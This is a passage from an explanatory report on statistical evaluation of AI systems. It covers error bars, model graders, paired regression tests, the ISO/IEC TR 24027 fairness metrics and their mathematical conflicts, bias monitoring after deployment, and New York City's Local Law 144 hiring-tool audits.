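| 500 questions, one run each | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 500 questions, five runs each | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 questions, one run each | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Doubling the number of questions improves an estimate of generalized accuracy more than asking the same questions five times, and it takes fewer than half as many answers. NIST points out that the usual shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, gives valid error bars for generalized accuracy but error bars that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

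Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with a *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, this treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The method gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. It also separated variation between questions (*B*) from variation between runs on the same question (*W*). A group of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Despite the similar averages, their results were more consistent from run to run on each table question and varied less from one question to another on the logic benchmark.

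A bank that can run only a few trials per task may be able to estimate the results it would have got from many. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) assumes that the success rates of individual tasks follow a mixture of beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its estimates from five trials per task were close to a reference based on 80.

Among other things, it estimates *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This measure can make a chatbot look too reliable. If the chatbot answers a question correctly 80% of the time, pass@3 is 99%, but the chance that three customers who ask that question all get a correct answer is only 51%.

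### Who grades the answers?

People can't read every reply, so developers often have another language model grade the replies against a written list of criteria. NAAIMES advises checking such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. Model graders have systematic biases that are often about as large as the differences between the systems being tested.

Even an unbiased grader can make a regression look smaller than it is. Suppose a grader passes 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If the true share of good replies falls from 90% to 80%, the share it passes falls from 87.5% to 80%, so the measured drop is a quarter smaller than the true one.

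A small sample of human grades can correct the grader's score. NAAIMES mentions a technique for this called *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose the grader passes 87% of 5,000 replies. Staff grade a random 200 of them and pass 166, while the grader passed 176 of the same 200. The grader's pass rate on the sample was 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 82%. If staff and the grader disagreed on 14 of the 200, the standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.7 if the bank had used only the human grades. The more closely the grader agrees with people, the larger this reduction in error.

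The bank could also split the replies equally among several graders. This costs no more than using one and evens out the graders' individual quirks, but it doesn't correct a preference they all share.

The grader can also change during continuous evaluation. If the bank moves to a stricter grader in June, the chatbot will seem to get worse that month. NAAIMES recommends using the same criteria and graders for every version in a comparison. It also advises keeping full logs, which would let the bank regrade May's replies with the new grader.

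The guidance also recommends using different questions for tuning and for the final score. A bank that rewrites its chatbot's instructions until the chatbot passes all 500 test questions has learned little about how it will answer new ones. The bank can still rerun the 500 questions to check for old faults, but it needs new questions to estimate how well the chatbot now performs.

### Has the new version got worse?

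Suppose the old version of the chatbot gets 410 of 500 questions right (82%) and the new one gets 395 (79%). If the bank treats these as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 500 + 0.79 × 0.21 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points.

The 3-point drop is then about 1.2 standard errors. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time, so the bank might well release the update.

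But both versions answered the same questions, so the bank can compare them one question at a time:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 385 | 25 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 80 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 35 questions on which the versions differ. If neither version were better, each of these would be equally likely to go either way:

*z* = (25 − 10) ÷ √(25 + 10) ≈ 2.5

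A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time, or 1.7% in the exact version of the test, which treats the 35 questions as coin tosses. The same two scores are now fairly strong evidence of a regression.

The separate-samples calculation is wrong because it assumes that the two versions' results on each question are independent. If they were, about 86 answers would have turned wrong and 71 right, and McNemar's test would also give a z-score of 1.2. But both versions were right or both were wrong on 465 of the 500 questions, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. Pairing the results by question removes this shared difficulty from the noise and reduces the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.2.

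*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the advantage on 40 pairs of language models. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as McNemar's test (range 1.33 to 5.39). In the chatbot example, the factor is about 4.5. A reduction that large is plausible for successive versions of one system, which tend to fail on the same questions.

Pairing, which means testing both methods on the same cases, can make even a small test informative. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven among the nine changed cases would have a probability of 3.9% under the exact test.

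Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If the 500 questions are 20 originals with 25 wordings each, one misunderstanding could cause all 25 new errors. *Can LLMs Recover Visual Evidence Lost to Token Compression?* (2026) recommends resampling by image when several questions concern the same one, so that those questions stay together. The bank would likewise resample whole groups of rewordings. The paper also recommends choosing comparisons in advance and adjusting for their number. A bank that runs 20 independent comparisons after an update, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

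To allow for variation between runs, the bank can run each question five times on each version and subtract one version's success rate from the other's for each question. This keeps the comparison paired and averages out much of the randomness. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the 500 differences divided by √500.

McNemar's test detects only a net change. If 30 answers turn wrong and 30 turn right, *z* is zero. Someone still has to read the 30 new errors, because they may include everything the chatbot tells customers about fraud.

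The bank also needs a sensible release rule. If it blocks only statistically significant regressions, a smaller test makes it easier to release a bad update. With 100 questions and the same proportions, five answers turn wrong and two turn right, so *z* falls to 1.1 and the bank releases the update. A better rule is to set the largest drop the bank can tolerate, say 2 points, and release an update only when the whole 95% confidence interval for the drop is below that limit. On the 500 questions, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.3 points, so the bank would hold the update back.

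## How does ISO/IEC TR 24027 measure bias?

A lender can retest its model every quarter and still miss that the model treats one group of applicants worse than another, because overall accuracy is an average across all applicants. ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), describes how to look for such differences. The basic method is to split the test data by group, calculate the same metrics for each group and compare the results.

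### Bias and fairness

ISO/IEC defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". This is a problem only when the bias is *unwanted*. A loan model has to treat likely defaulters differently from likely repayers, and a classifier with no bias in this sense would give everyone the same label.

ISO/IEC declines to define fairness because ideas of it vary across cultures, generations and political opinions. Roughly, it uses "bias" for a system's inputs and workings, and "unfairness" for the effects on people. Either can occur without the other. A university that mostly hires people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them, but that can be fair. If the university rejected every candidate, it would be unbiased, but qualified candidates could still call it unfair. ISO/IEC doesn't always keep to this distinction. In its worked examples, it calls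 a loan model "unbiased" when the gaps in outcomes between groups are small enough.

### Where unwanted bias comes from

ISO/IEC sorts the sources into human cognition, data and engineering decisions.

Bias from human cognition can come from developers' assumptions. For example, a developer might write a rule that sends applicants without a regular salary to a separate model, which could disadvantage the self-employed. Gaps in data can also cause bias. Some groups of patients have less complete medical histories because their care is more fragmented, so a model may make worse predictions for them. An engineering decision, such as setting a threshold by hand, can bias a model's decisions if the model later updates on new data and the old threshold no longer suits it.

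The sources of bias overlap. For example, a model that predicts reoffending learns from records of arrests and convictions, which depend partly on police attitudes. If the police arrest members of one group too often, the model will overestimate that group's risk, even if its developers made no mistakes.

Removing the protected attribute often doesn't help, because other features can stand in for it. A title such as "Mr" or "Ms" reveals an applicant's gender, and a postcode may reveal their race. ISO/IEC calls these features *proxy variables*. The lender therefore has to check the results for each group, even if its model never uses group membership.

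### Four metrics and one example

The metrics start from a *confusion matrix*, which compares a system's decisions with the truth. Suppose the lender tests its model on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and knows which are qualified, meaning they would repay.

| | A, qualified | A, unqualified | B, qualified | B, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| Rejected | 12 | 32 | 6 | 56 |
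| Total | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Qualified applicants whom the model approves for a loan are true positives, and unqualified applicants whom it approves are false positives. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the model approves, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom it approves.

Let Ŷ be the decision (1 for approval), Y the truth (1 for qualified) and G the group. ISO/IEC defines four metrics.

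*Demographic parity* means equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

*Equality of opportunity* means equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

*Predictive equality* means equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

*Equalized odds* means that both the true positive rates and the false positive rates are equal.

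The results for the lender are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 56/100 = 56% | 38/100 = 38% |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 8/40 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% |
| Precision | 48/56 = 86% | 24/38 = 63% |

Equalized odds holds, so a qualified applicant has the same chance of a loan in either group. Demographic parity fails by 18 percentage points. (In groups this small, chance alone could shift the rates by several points, but the example ignores this.)

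*Precision* is the share of approved applicants who are qualified. Equal precision across groups, known as *predictive parity*, also fails here. ISO/IEC doesn't include it among its fairness metrics, although it was central to the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness.

### Why the metrics conflict

That dispute concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

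Both claims were true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the two kinds of equality conflict when the groups have different *base rates*. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that actually has the outcome in question. In the data she analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending.

To see why, take a group of *N* applicants. The number of true positives is *p* × TPR × *N*, and the number of false positives is (1 − *p*) × FPR × *N*. Dividing the second by the first gives a rearranged version of Chouldechova's equation:

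(1 − precision) ÷ precision = ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (FPR ÷ TPR)

If equalized odds holds, FPR ÷ TPR is the same for both groups, and in the lender's case it is 0.25. The right-hand side is then 0.17 for group A, where *p* is 0.6, and 0.58 for group B, where *p* is 0.3, so precision has to differ. To match group A's precision without rejecting more qualified applicants, the lender would have to approve only 4 of group B's 70 unqualified applicants instead of 14. Group B's false positive rate would then be 6%, compared with 20% for group A, so equalized odds would fail.

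Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. The approval rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, then:

gap in approval rates = (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 points

The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which means the model can't tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a hypothetical example of such a model. A bank shortlists 30% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified mortgage applicants in each group. This meets both criteria, but it is no better than choosing 30% of applicants at random. The gap widens as the model improves, and a perfect model would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

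Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Suppose each applicant's score is an estimated probability of repaying. Their three conditions are:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the applicants in each group with a score of 70%, 70% repay, and likewise for every other score.
- Applicants who repay have the same average score, *y*, in both groups.
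- Applicants who default have the same average score, *x*, in both groups.

If the scores in a group are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who repay. Dividing by the size of the group gives:

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, so *x* = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × (1 − *y*)

For group A, *x* = 1.5 × (1 − *y*). For group B, *x* ≈ 0.43 × (1 − *y*). Both can be true only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means the model gives every repayer a score of 100% and every defaulter a score of 0%.

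So the only exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. One way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless. The conditions are slightly easier to meet for yes-or-no decisions, because a model with no false positives has a precision of 100% in every group, even if it misses some qualified applicants. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so it would still apply if loan officers replaced the model.

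### How much room is left?

Some pairs of criteria are compatible even when base rates differ. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that demographic parity can hold together with either equality of opportunity alone or predictive parity. But meeting two criteria at once may not be desirable. The lender would have to approve 32 unqualified applicants in group B instead of 14 to reach a 56% approval rate there while keeping the group's true positive rate at 80%.

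TR 24027 describes a hypothetical lender that approves 70 of 100 immigrants and 70 of 100 non-immigrants, which satisfies demographic parity. In each group, 65 of the 70 people approved are creditworthy, which satisfies predictive parity. However, the lender turns away 15 of the 80 creditworthy immigrants (19%) and only 5 of the 70 creditworthy non-immigrants (7%). ISO/IEC warns that this could expose the company to accusations of discrimination.

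The lender can also allow small differences between groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) showed that many models can have nearly equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. For example, suppose 50% of group B were qualified instead of 30%, and the model had a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 16% for that group. Its precision would be 83%, so all three measures would be within 5 points of group A's.

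This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the allowed differences shrink towards zero, the base rates must become nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. A 5-point margin is easier to meet than exact equality, but the original example still doesn't meet it. With 30% of group B qualified, even a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15% would give a precision of only 71%, compared with 86% for group A.

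### Which metric should the lender choose?

Demographic parity is the easiest to check because it doesn't require ground truth. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry, say that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it for this reason. They recommend comparing base rates before relying on it.

The philosopher Brian Hedden notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that even a model that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would violate demographic parity if base rates differed. For the lender, raising group B's approval rate to 56% would mean approving 18 more applicants, at least 12 of them unqualified. Some of those people would end up with debts they couldn't repay.

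One reply is that the recorded base rates may be wrong. Chouldechova raises this problem for crime, since many offenders are never caught and police may catch more of them in one group than another. The problem is less serious for loans, because the lender sees who repays, though only among the people it approved. Demographic parity can also serve a purpose other than accuracy. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and university admissions, where an institution may want or need to hire or admit people in equal proportion across groups, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

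The argument for equal error rates is that people who behave the same way should face the same risk of a mistake. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences is then the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences. If the rates are 40% and 20%, the minimum is zero and the maximum is ten months, the group with the higher rate serves two months more on average. She suggests that it may sometimes be best to give up predictive parity, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

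In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue against equalising error rates across groups. Error rates depend partly on how risk is distributed within a group, so they can differ even when a model estimates everyone's risk correctly. Equalising them often means treating some low-risk people as high-risk, which can harm members of every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone.

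Accurate estimates may require protected attributes. A woman is usually less likely to later commit a violent crime than a man with a similar criminal record, so a model that ignores gender can overestimate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that some jurisdictions, such as Wisconsin, use gender-specific tools for this reason.

A single threshold is only as fair as the risk estimates it is applied to. Suppose a lender looks only at postcodes, and 20% of borrowers in one neighbourhood default. A score of 20% for everybody there is calibrated. But if the lender rejects anyone with a risk above 10%, it turns away the whole neighbourhood, including the 80% who would have repaid. Income and payment history might have identified many of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar example and compare it to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to particular areas. They also accept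 that different thresholds may sometimes be justified, for example to improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

Hedden argues that calibration is the only proposed statistical criterion that might be necessary for fairness. In a simplified version of his example, each person has a coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. One room has ten people with 90% coins and ten with 10% coins, while another has ten with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. Half the coins in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal. The expected false positive rate is nevertheless 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, even though the algorithm does not seem to have treated anyone unfairly.

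Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reply that the argument doesn't apply to most automated decision-making systems in use today. They agree that the criteria aren't necessary for every system, but think they may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. One difference is that a lender doesn't know a borrower's chance of repaying and has to estimate it, and may do so better for one group than for another.

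A single threshold seems the best starting point for the lender, because a bad loan also harms the borrower. The lender should still compare error rates, since Hedden himself allows that a gap can be evidence of unfairness. If the model approved 80% of qualified applicants in group A but only 55% in group B, its features might carry less information about group B, a problem ISO/IEC calls *informativeness*. In that case, the lender should look for better data before it considers changing the threshold.

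### What TR 24027 leaves to the user

ISO/IEC TR 24027 doesn't say which metric to use. It suggests choosing and justifying the metrics before testing, along with the relevant groups and the largest acceptable difference, which it calls "delta". As a Technical Report, it can't require any of this.

These choices can decide the result. In another example from ISO/IEC TR 24027, a lender tests its model for demographic parity and equality of opportunity, both to within 2%. The model passes because it approves 88% of immigrants and 90% of non-immigrants, with true positive rates of 98% and 99%. But its false positive rates are 0% and 10%, so it would have failed a test of equalized odds with the same 2% limit. The 10% is one person out of ten, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

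The 2% limit could also mean either percentage points or a relative difference. The model rejects 12% of immigrants and 10% of non-immigrants, which meets a limit of 2 percentage points but not a relative limit of 2%, since immigrants are 20% more likely to be rejected. ISO/IEC doesn't explain when to use which measure, or recommend 2% as a general limit.

The choice of groups can hide a problem completely. Suppose the lender receives 50 applications from each of these groups:

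| Approved | Younger | Older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Men | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The approval rate is 50% for women, men, younger people and older people, but only 20% for younger women and older men. ISO/IEC TR 24027 warns about such combinations of groups but leaves the user to decide which to check.

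A supplier can therefore pick a metric, grouping and delta that make its model look good. The lender should ask for the full confusion matrix for each group so it can calculate all four metrics itself.

TR 24027 remains in use. Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026) is a national edition of it. In Europe, AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* page also lists a draft standard, prEN 18283, whose title includes "requirements for managing bias".

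### Why the metrics fit free text poorly

Calculating the four metrics requires a decision, a correct answer and a group for each person. A lender has all three for a loan application once it knows whether the applicant repaid. All three may be missing when a bank's chatbot answers a customer, because the reply may not be a decision, there is often no single correct reply, and the bank may not know anything about the customer.

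The reply can also harm people other than the customer. ISO/IEC TR 24027 lists stereotyping, denigration and the failure to represent a group among the effects that people may consider unfair. But its metrics are for classifiers, though it refers to similar methods for systems that predict numbers. If the chatbot tells a joke about pensioners to a 30-year-old, comparing error rates between younger and older customers won't detect the problem.

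The bank can use the metrics if it first turns each reply into a yes or no. For example, it could test whether the chatbot quotes the right fee as often for people who write in a second language as for native speakers. This measures what ISO/IEC calls quality of service, but not whether the replies are condescending.

The grader that scores the replies may also be biased. Suppose 90% of the chatbot's replies are good for both native speakers and everyone else, and an AI grader wrongly passes 20% of the bad ones in each group. If it wrongly fails 5% of good replies to native speakers and 15% of good replies to everyone else, the measured pass rates will be 87.5% and 78.5%. The bank would see a 9-point gap between the groups, caused entirely by the grader.

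Metamorphic testing doesn't require a known correct answer. The bank can send the same question twice, changing only the customer's name, and compare the two replies. The bank still has to decide which differences matter, since the wording may vary between runs even when the name stays the same. TR 24027 gives no metric for that comparison.

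## Can bias be measured continuously once a system is in use?

Before release, the lender can calculate the metrics in TR 24027 on past loans. Once the system is live, the lender knows every decision but often doesn't know the applicant's group, and it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If it knows the groups, it can track their approval rates closely, but it can estimate error rates only roughly and after a delay.

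### When the lender doesn't know who is in which group

Lenders often don't know an applicant's ethnicity, either because the law restricts what they can ask or because applicants prefer not to answer. The most direct remedy is to ask, keep the answers away from the model and use them only for testing. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791, 2024) gives a similar example in its final draft, in which a developer excludes gender from a credit model's training data but keeps it as metadata for bias tests. Asking works if enough people answer and they resemble the people who don't.

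The lender can calculate how much the missing answers matter. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this for hiring tools in New York City by supposing that every applicant of unknown group belonged to the group in question. If a tool selects *a* of the *n* applicants known to be in a group, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then:

*a* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*a* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

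Suppose the lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 90 of 200 in group B, and another 100 applicants left the question blank. Group B's recorded approval rate is 45%, or 0.9 times group A's. The bounds on group B's true rate are 30% and 63%, or 0.6 and 1.27 times group A's recorded rate.

The lender can narrow this range because it knows that it approved 48 of the 100. At worst for group B, all 52 rejected applicants belong to B and all 48 approved ones to A, which gives a ratio of 0.68. At best, the rejected applicants all belong to A and the approved ones to B, which gives a ratio of 1.17. So 100 blank answers out of 1,300 can still hide a large gap.

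Another remedy is to infer each person's group from their surname and postcode. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the inference is wrong for 20% of each. If these errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions within each group, the measured gap is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60% of the true one, so a measured gap of 12 points means a true gap of 20. But the loan model may use postcodes too, and its decisions could then be related to the errors. At the extreme, if its decisions depend only on the same information as the inference, a measured gap of 12 points means a true gap of about 7.

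To find out which is closer to the truth, the lender needs a sample of applicants whose group it knows. It also has to refresh that sample, because the error rate of the inference can change. If the true gap stays at 20 points and the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, the measured gap grows from 12 points to 16.

### The people the lender turned away

Approval rates don't depend on outcomes, so the lender can compare them across groups the same day. Once the loans have been repaid or defaulted on, it can also compare precision, which depends only on the people it approved. True and false positive rates are harder to compare, because they depend on how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

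The main remedy is to approve a few rejected applicants at random. Suppose group B in the earlier example were ten times as large. The model approves 380 of its 1,000 applicants, and 240 of them repay. It rejects the other 620, of whom 60 would have repaid, but the lender doesn't know this. The lender therefore lends to 62 of the 620 at random, and six repay. Since 62 is a tenth of 620, the lender estimates that 60 of the rejected applicants would have repaid, which gives an estimated true positive rate of 240 ÷ (240 + 60) = 80%.

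Six is a small number, though, so the 95% range for the true positive rate is wide, from about 66% to 91%. The experiment also leaves 56 people with loans they couldn't repay. The lender could limit the harm by sampling only applicants just below the cut-off, but then it would learn nothing about those further down. The selection also has to be random, because the estimate will be wrong if loan officers can swap in applicants they prefer.

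A cheaper remedy is to use how approved applicants repaid to predict whether rejected applicants with similar records would have repaid. This assumes that people with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay, whether or not the lender approved them. Suppose officers approved only those self-employed applicants who brought convincing accounts to the interview, and nobody recorded the accounts. The approved applicants would then be more likely to repay than the rejected ones, so the lender would overestimate how many good borrowers it turned away and underestimate its true positive rate.

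### Small groups

Even with complete data, many groups are too small for monthly figures to be reliable. Suppose 30 qualified people from group B apply each month and the underlying true positive rate is 0.80. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.07, so a monthly rate of 0.70 or 0.90 could easily be due to chance.

How many people would the lender need to detect a real fall to 0.70 between two periods? With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the usual formula gives:

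*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290 qualified people in each period

At 30 a month, that means almost ten months of data before the change and ten after. If the lender compared two single months, it would detect the fall only about 15% of the time. Smaller changes take far more data:

| True positive rate falls from 0.80 to | Qualified people in each period | Months in each period |
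|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | About 80 | 3 |
| 0.70 | About 290 | 10 |
| 0.75 | About 1,090 | 36 |

These figures are for a lender that knows which applicants are qualified. A lender needs data on more applicants if it has to estimate part of that from a random sample of those it rejected, or if it wants to look at women in group B separately.

One remedy is a large baseline. If thousands of old loans had established the starting rate at 0.80, about 140 new qualified applicants would be enough to detect a fall to 0.70. This assumes the old applicants are comparable with the new ones.

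The lender can also pool several months, which assumes that the rate is steady within the pooled period. Nine months at 0.80 followed by three at 0.70 average 0.775, so an annual figure would hide most of the fall. Another option is a statistical model that pulls a small group's estimate towards those of similar groups. This reduces noise but assumes the groups are alike, which is questionable when testing whether the system treats them differently. Checking many groups every month also produces false alarms, as drift detection does.

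### When decisions change the data

The lender's decisions affect who applies later. Suppose 300 qualified people from group B apply in one year and the lender approves 165 of them, a true positive rate of 55%. The following year, 90 qualified people it would have rejected hear about the earlier rejections and don't apply. The lender again approves 165, but now out of 210, so the true positive rate rises to 79%. The monitoring report shows a big improvement, although group B received no more loans than before.

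To catch this, the lender can compare each group's share of applications with its share of the local population. This assumes that the groups' demand for credit hasn't changed for some other reason. Retraining can make the problem worse, because the new training data contain repayment records only for people whom the old model approved. Random approvals help here too, since they add records for some of the people the model would have rejected. ISO/IEC TS 12791 also suggests monitoring how the make-up of the training data changes when an organisation retrains its model.

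The population can also change for reasons unrelated to the lender. In the earlier example, equalized odds held, with 60% of group A and 30% of group B qualified. Suppose a local factory closes and the qualified share of group B falls to 20%, while the group's true and false positive rates stay at 80% and 20%. Equalized odds still holds, so a lender that tracked only that measure would see no change. But the gap in approval rates grows from 18 points to 24, and precision in group B falls from 63% to 50%. If the lender tracked only approval rates, it would conclude that its model had become more biased. It needs both measures, along with the base rates, to work out what happened.

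### New York City's annual audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the best evidence on what happens when a government requires regular bias measurements. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers may use certain automated hiring or promotion tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

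The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group rate. The result is the group's *impact ratio*, a measure of demographic parity. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

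For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison may not reflect how an employer uses the scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top ten, and they are eight men and two women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

The auditor can also pool data from several jobs, or from several employers that use the same tool. An imaginary employer with two vacancies shows what can go wrong:

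| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75, for B |
| Office | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75, for B |
| Both together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 0.80, for A |

Group B does worse in both jobs, but the pooled audit has no ratio below 0.8 and makes group A look disadvantaged. This happens because most of group B applied for the job that was easier to get. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that real hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

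Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and sometimes for most applicants. Where an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, they applied the bounds described above and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That's a worst case, since it puts all of those applicants in one group. When they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

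Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 10,000 applicants, this rule could exclude a group of 199 people, which is large enough to estimate a selection rate to within about 7 percentage points. A threshold based on the number of people in a group would make more sense than one based on the group's share of the data.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records from real use, which the rules allow when there isn't enough real data. Some of the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those audits can't show anything about how the tool treats people.

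The audits are even weaker as a way to follow bias over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones, and some employers or auditors had replaced the old report at the same web address. The reports often lacked a version number, so a reader couldn't tell whether a different impact ratio reflected a new model or new applicants. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the law also lets auditors exclude particular time periods if they disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for a firm that does the audits, report challenges including data reliability and the choice of metrics in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

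### Did employers comply?

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider can't check how much weight each gives a score. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a researcher can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

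It also makes the published results hard to interpret. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. An employer with poor results could have withheld its report or stopped giving the tool so much weight. (The 96% is compatible with Gerchick's finding that over half of audits contained a ratio below 0.8, because a single report contains around 30 ratios.)

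In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where DCWP had found one. The low number of known breaches is therefore a poor measure of how many employers comply.

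DCWP agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, the law firm WilmerHale expects DCWP's enforcement in general to be more aggressive now that it has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

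Better enforcement would produce more audits, but employers still wouldn't have to act on bad results. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that DCWP's guidance confirms this. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, so an employer that publishes a low impact ratio and does nothing may be giving future claimants evidence. That gives employers a reason not to measure. Continuous evaluation still lacks a rule, set in advance, for what happens when results are bad.

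### What the newer documents add

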